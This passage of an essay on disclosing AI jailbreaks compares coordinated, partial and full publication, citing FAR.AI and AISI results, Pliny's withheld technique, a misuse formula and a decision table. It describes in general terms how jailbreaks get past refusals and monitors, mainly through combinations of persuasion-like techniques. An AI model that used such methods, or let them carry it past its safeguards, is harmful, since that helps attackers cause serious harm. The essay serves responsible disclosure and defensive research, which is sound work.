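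People who find jailbreaks but distrust the official reporting channels may sell or publish them instead. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there were no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. Others publish in anger or to force a quick fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break promises to finders. Strict secrecy can therefore lead to more uncontrolled disclosure.

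### The case for coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is meant to use the prospect of publication to press a company to fix a flaw, without giving attackers details they could exploit before the fix. The finder reports the flaw privately, agrees to wait, traditionally a few months in cybersecurity, and then publishes. Under the older cybersecurity norms, the finder could also warn other affected companies during the wait.

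The deadline gives the developer a reason to act, but developers disagree about what is urgent. Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution that one developer had responded to a serious universal jailbreak with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as a top priority. If the finder waited for both to finish their fixes, the slower developer would decide when the public found out.

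Coordinated disclosure can also leave the full prompt unpublished. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping it confidential even after the waiting period, a position closer to the developers' than to Pliny's.

### What publishers have done

In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues told the affected developers about an automated attack before releasing their code and paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

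FAR.AI was more cautious three years later. Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted version of their leaderboard report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The public version gives success rates for every model and describes the broad kinds of technique, but omits some details of the successful attacks. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

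This arrangement lets qualified people check the results without giving everyone the attacks. It also leaves FAR.AI to decide who counts as established, which could exclude a capable amateur.

AISI publicly reports how strong the defences are. In his talk, Davies gave break times and success rates, which show that every system failed and that some took much longer to break than others. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* announces a way past the best-defended systems and presents such research as a means of strengthening safeguards.

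On 24 July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a technique that worked on all the leading models but withheld it, departing from the usual practice of open publication. An advocate of transparency might do this out of concern about misuse. But a technique also stays valuable for longer when developers can't study it, so withholding one doesn't necessarily mean the finder considers it dangerous.

The claim is hard to assess because outsiders don't have the technique to test. It is plausible for GPT-5.6, which AISI had already jailbroken repeatedly. It would be more surprising for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had disputed Pliny's previous claim about that model. The clean result in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 doesn't refute the claim, because the technique might have worked only on the earlier model or fallen below Anthropic's highest grade. A private demonstration to AISI or another independent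 tester could settle the matter without releasing the prompt.

### How far the software analogy goes

Most proposals for disclosing jailbreaks borrow from software security, where researchers have argued about the same choices for decades. The comparison is useful, but jailbreaks differ from software vulnerabilities in some ways that favour secrecy and others that favour openness.

The end of an embargo is a less natural time to publish everything about a jailbreak than about a software flaw, because new wording can get the jailbreak past a repair. But some software flaws can't be repaired either. In June, researchers at Paradigm Shift published an attack on a hardware flaw in iPhones that still run Apple's latest system, according to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026). The following month, a judge in a trade secrets lawsuit ordered the attack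 taken offline, according to Chawake's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (2026). By then anyone interested had had weeks to save a copy, and someone who publishes a jailbreak prompt can't count on taking it back either.

One large advantage of commercial chat models over ordinary software is that the developer runs them. When OpenAI updates a classifier, the new version protects every conversation at once. Software makers have to wait for customers to install a patch, and Gleave noted that hospitals can take more than a year. Attackers can also compare the patched program with the old one to locate the flaw, but they can't inspect a classifier that runs on OpenAI's servers. An embargo on publishing jailbreaks of these models could therefore be fairly short.

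That advantage disappears when one technique works on many companies' models. The CERT Coordination Center's 2025 note covered two jailbreaks that affected products from several developers, and a fix by one developer did not protect the others' products. When a flaw is in a shared software component, the organisation that maintains the component can usually issue one patch for everybody, whereas each AI developer has to build and test its own defence.

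Software flaws and jailbreaks also endanger different people. A software flaw mainly endangers the software's users, who can switch it off or watch for attacks once the flaw is published. A jailbreak's victims may never have used the model. If someone uses a jailbreak to plan an attack with a pathogen, knowing about it in advance would do little to help the people who fall ill. This weakens one of the traditional arguments for full disclosure, that users need the details to defend themselves. Publication can still help protect potential victims indirectly, by leading customers and governments to demand better safeguards.

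A case from software security also suggests that even partial disclosure can help attackers. In October 2026, the security firm Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack on flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The video showed the attack working on several targets but gave few other details. According to an account on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, copies spread after the video was deleted and helped others develop working attacks sooner. The flaws had already leaked, so the video was only one of the causes.

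Wiz Research had found the first of the flaws in August with the help of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. Similar tools can help people reconstruct an attack from an incomplete description. A redaction that would have been enough a few years ago may give less protection now, and finders should consider what a capable model could infer from the details they publish.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

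Timm and colleagues expect exact public prompts to lose force while the mechanisms behind them carry over to new versions. If they are right, publishing a prompt helps attackers only briefly, while publishing an explanation gives both attackers and defenders knowledge that stays useful. But they did not measure this, and the unchanged prompt that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a clear counterexample, which shows that an exact prompt loses force only on models whose developers patch it.

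0DIN's catalogue shows a similar decline for Anthropic's models, from 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7 to 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN considers 11 a minimum because its testing stopped when Anthropic suspended the model. Publication may not explain the decline, because 0DIN gives the full prompts only to paying customers and Anthropic had made Fable 5's filters much stricter in general.

FAR.AI's leaderboard is a better comparison. All four developers could read the public sources from which FAR.AI took most of its techniques, but FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks only in Google's and xAI's models. Developers could use the published information to build better defences, but they didn't have to, and attackers could use it against any model that remained weak.

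The same test can be used to decide what to withhold. Gleave said that many of the most effective techniques aren't technical and resemble persuading a gullible person. Attackers can think of these themselves, so hiding the general idea achieves little. But he also said that almost none of them work alone, and FAR.AI's expert found far more successful combinations than random search did, so much of the skill lies in choosing the combination. Publishing the broad class of weakness without the combination, as Barton-Cooper did, withholds the part that is hardest to rediscover.

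Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage in preventing models from giving detailed harmful help over many turns, though he spent most of his decade in the field believing the problem couldn't be solved. For an attack to succeed, the model has to understand the harmful request and keep helping for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. If he is right, information about attacks should help well-defended developers more than their attackers, because developers can use each example to improve a monitor that covers many variations of the attack.

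He is much less hopeful about open-weight models, which FAR.AI has always broken within a few hours. Davies reported that they were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Developers of open-weight models can't add a monitor to copies that other people run, so the same information mostly helps attackers.

None of this evidence measures misuse directly. To do that, a developer would have to count how often people used a technique before publication, between publication and repair, and after repair. Only developers have the logs for this, and they could publish the counts without revealing the technique.

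### Papers that teach nothing new

Javier Rando's *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper* (2025) raises a different objection to publication, that many jailbreak papers teach nothing new. By 2025 researchers already knew that ordinary safety training did not reliably prevent jailbreaks. Publishing another working prompt gives attackers another method, but it may not help researchers understand why refusals fail or how to improve them.

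One reply is that a familiar attack can still be informative when tried on a new model. The old jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed that the company had not fixed a known weakness. FAR.AI could also build its test only because others had published so many individual techniques, including some that must have seemed repetitive at the time.

These replies justify publishing retests and collections of results, but not necessarily more prompts. The DeepSeek retest was useful because it reported the model's name, the effort involved and the success rate. Rando's objection is strongest against a paper that only tests a slightly different prompt on models known to be weak. A paper that explains the failure, tests a defence its makers considered strong, or improves how researchers measure success could help defenders more than attackers.

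### Showing harmful answers

Journalists and researchers need to publish enough evidence to make their claims credible. In an interview with Pliny, VentureBeat printed a complete jailbreak prompt and reported that it made OpenAI's GPT-4o write explicit lyrics and try to diagnose illness from X-ray images. Few readers needed the prompt to understand the story, and anyone could try it on requests more harmful than these.

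A reporter can get a claim checked without printing the technique. Moussouris's comments on the Amazon report gave the public an expert's judgement without the details, though they would have been more convincing if a journalist, not Anthropic, had chosen the expert. If nobody independent has checked a jailbreak, the headline should call it a claim, but several outlets reported Pliny's June claim as fact.

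Researchers who publish transcripts face a harder problem, because the answer may be more dangerous than the prompt. Timm and colleagues printed two shortened examples, one about chemical weapons and one about hacking. They included the request and part of the answer but left out the jailbreak, and gave the full text only to the companies concerned. A short extract is usually enough to show that a model didn't refuse.

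Someone who knows the subject should choose the extract, because others may not recognise which detail in a long answer matters. Even a flawed answer may be unsafe to print, since a knowledgeable reader may be able to correct it.

Test materials need the same care. The lists of harmful details that FAR.AI's judges used could help an attacker recognise a good answer or fill the gaps in a bad one. Gleave also discussed the risks of publishing collections of questions that models should never answer. But other developers need such questions to test their own models, so it makes sense to share them privately. Software for provoking bad behaviour in models is also worth checking before release, since Barton-Cooper turned such a tool into a jailbreak in a few hours.

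### Severity and repairability

A simple calculation helps to show when full publication is worth the risk. Suppose a repair would take *W* weeks after a private report and *w* weeks after publication, and that publication multiplies the weekly amount of misuse by *k*. Total misuse before the repair is lower with publication only if:

*k* × *w* < *W*

If public pressure shortens a repair from 26 weeks to two, publication reduces misuse as long as it makes the technique less than 13 times as popular. If the developer would have taken only four weeks without that pressure, publication must make the technique less than twice as popular. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation ignores both misuse through new wordings after the repair and what the public learns.

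The formula does show why the number of people who already have the technique matters so much. If thousands are using it, publication adds few new users and *k* is close to one. If only the finder has it, there is almost no misuse before publication and *k* could be very large, so even a slow private fix is safer than publishing.

Partial disclosure is often the best choice. A finder who publishes a jailbreak's success rates and says that the developer hasn't answered their report puts pressure on the developer, while giving attackers much less than the prompt would. For open-weight models, publication can't speed up repairs to copies people have already downloaded, so releasing the prompt only lets more people use it. The results are still worth publishing because they can influence the next model and warn anyone thinking of building on the current one.

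| | The developer can repair it | Downloaded copies can't be repaired |
|---|---|---|
| **The answers add little to existing tools** | Publish the method after a short notice period, and the prompt if others need it to check the result | Publish the results and the method |
| **The answers could help cause serious harm** | Report privately, publish the results after a repair or a fixed deadline, and keep the prompt confidential | Warn governments and the developer, publish general results, and keep the prompt and method confidential |

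A finder who is unsure how much of a jailbreak to publish should start with the more cautious option, since they can publish more later. They can't withdraw a prompt once it is public, and it can become more dangerous if it still works on a more capable model.
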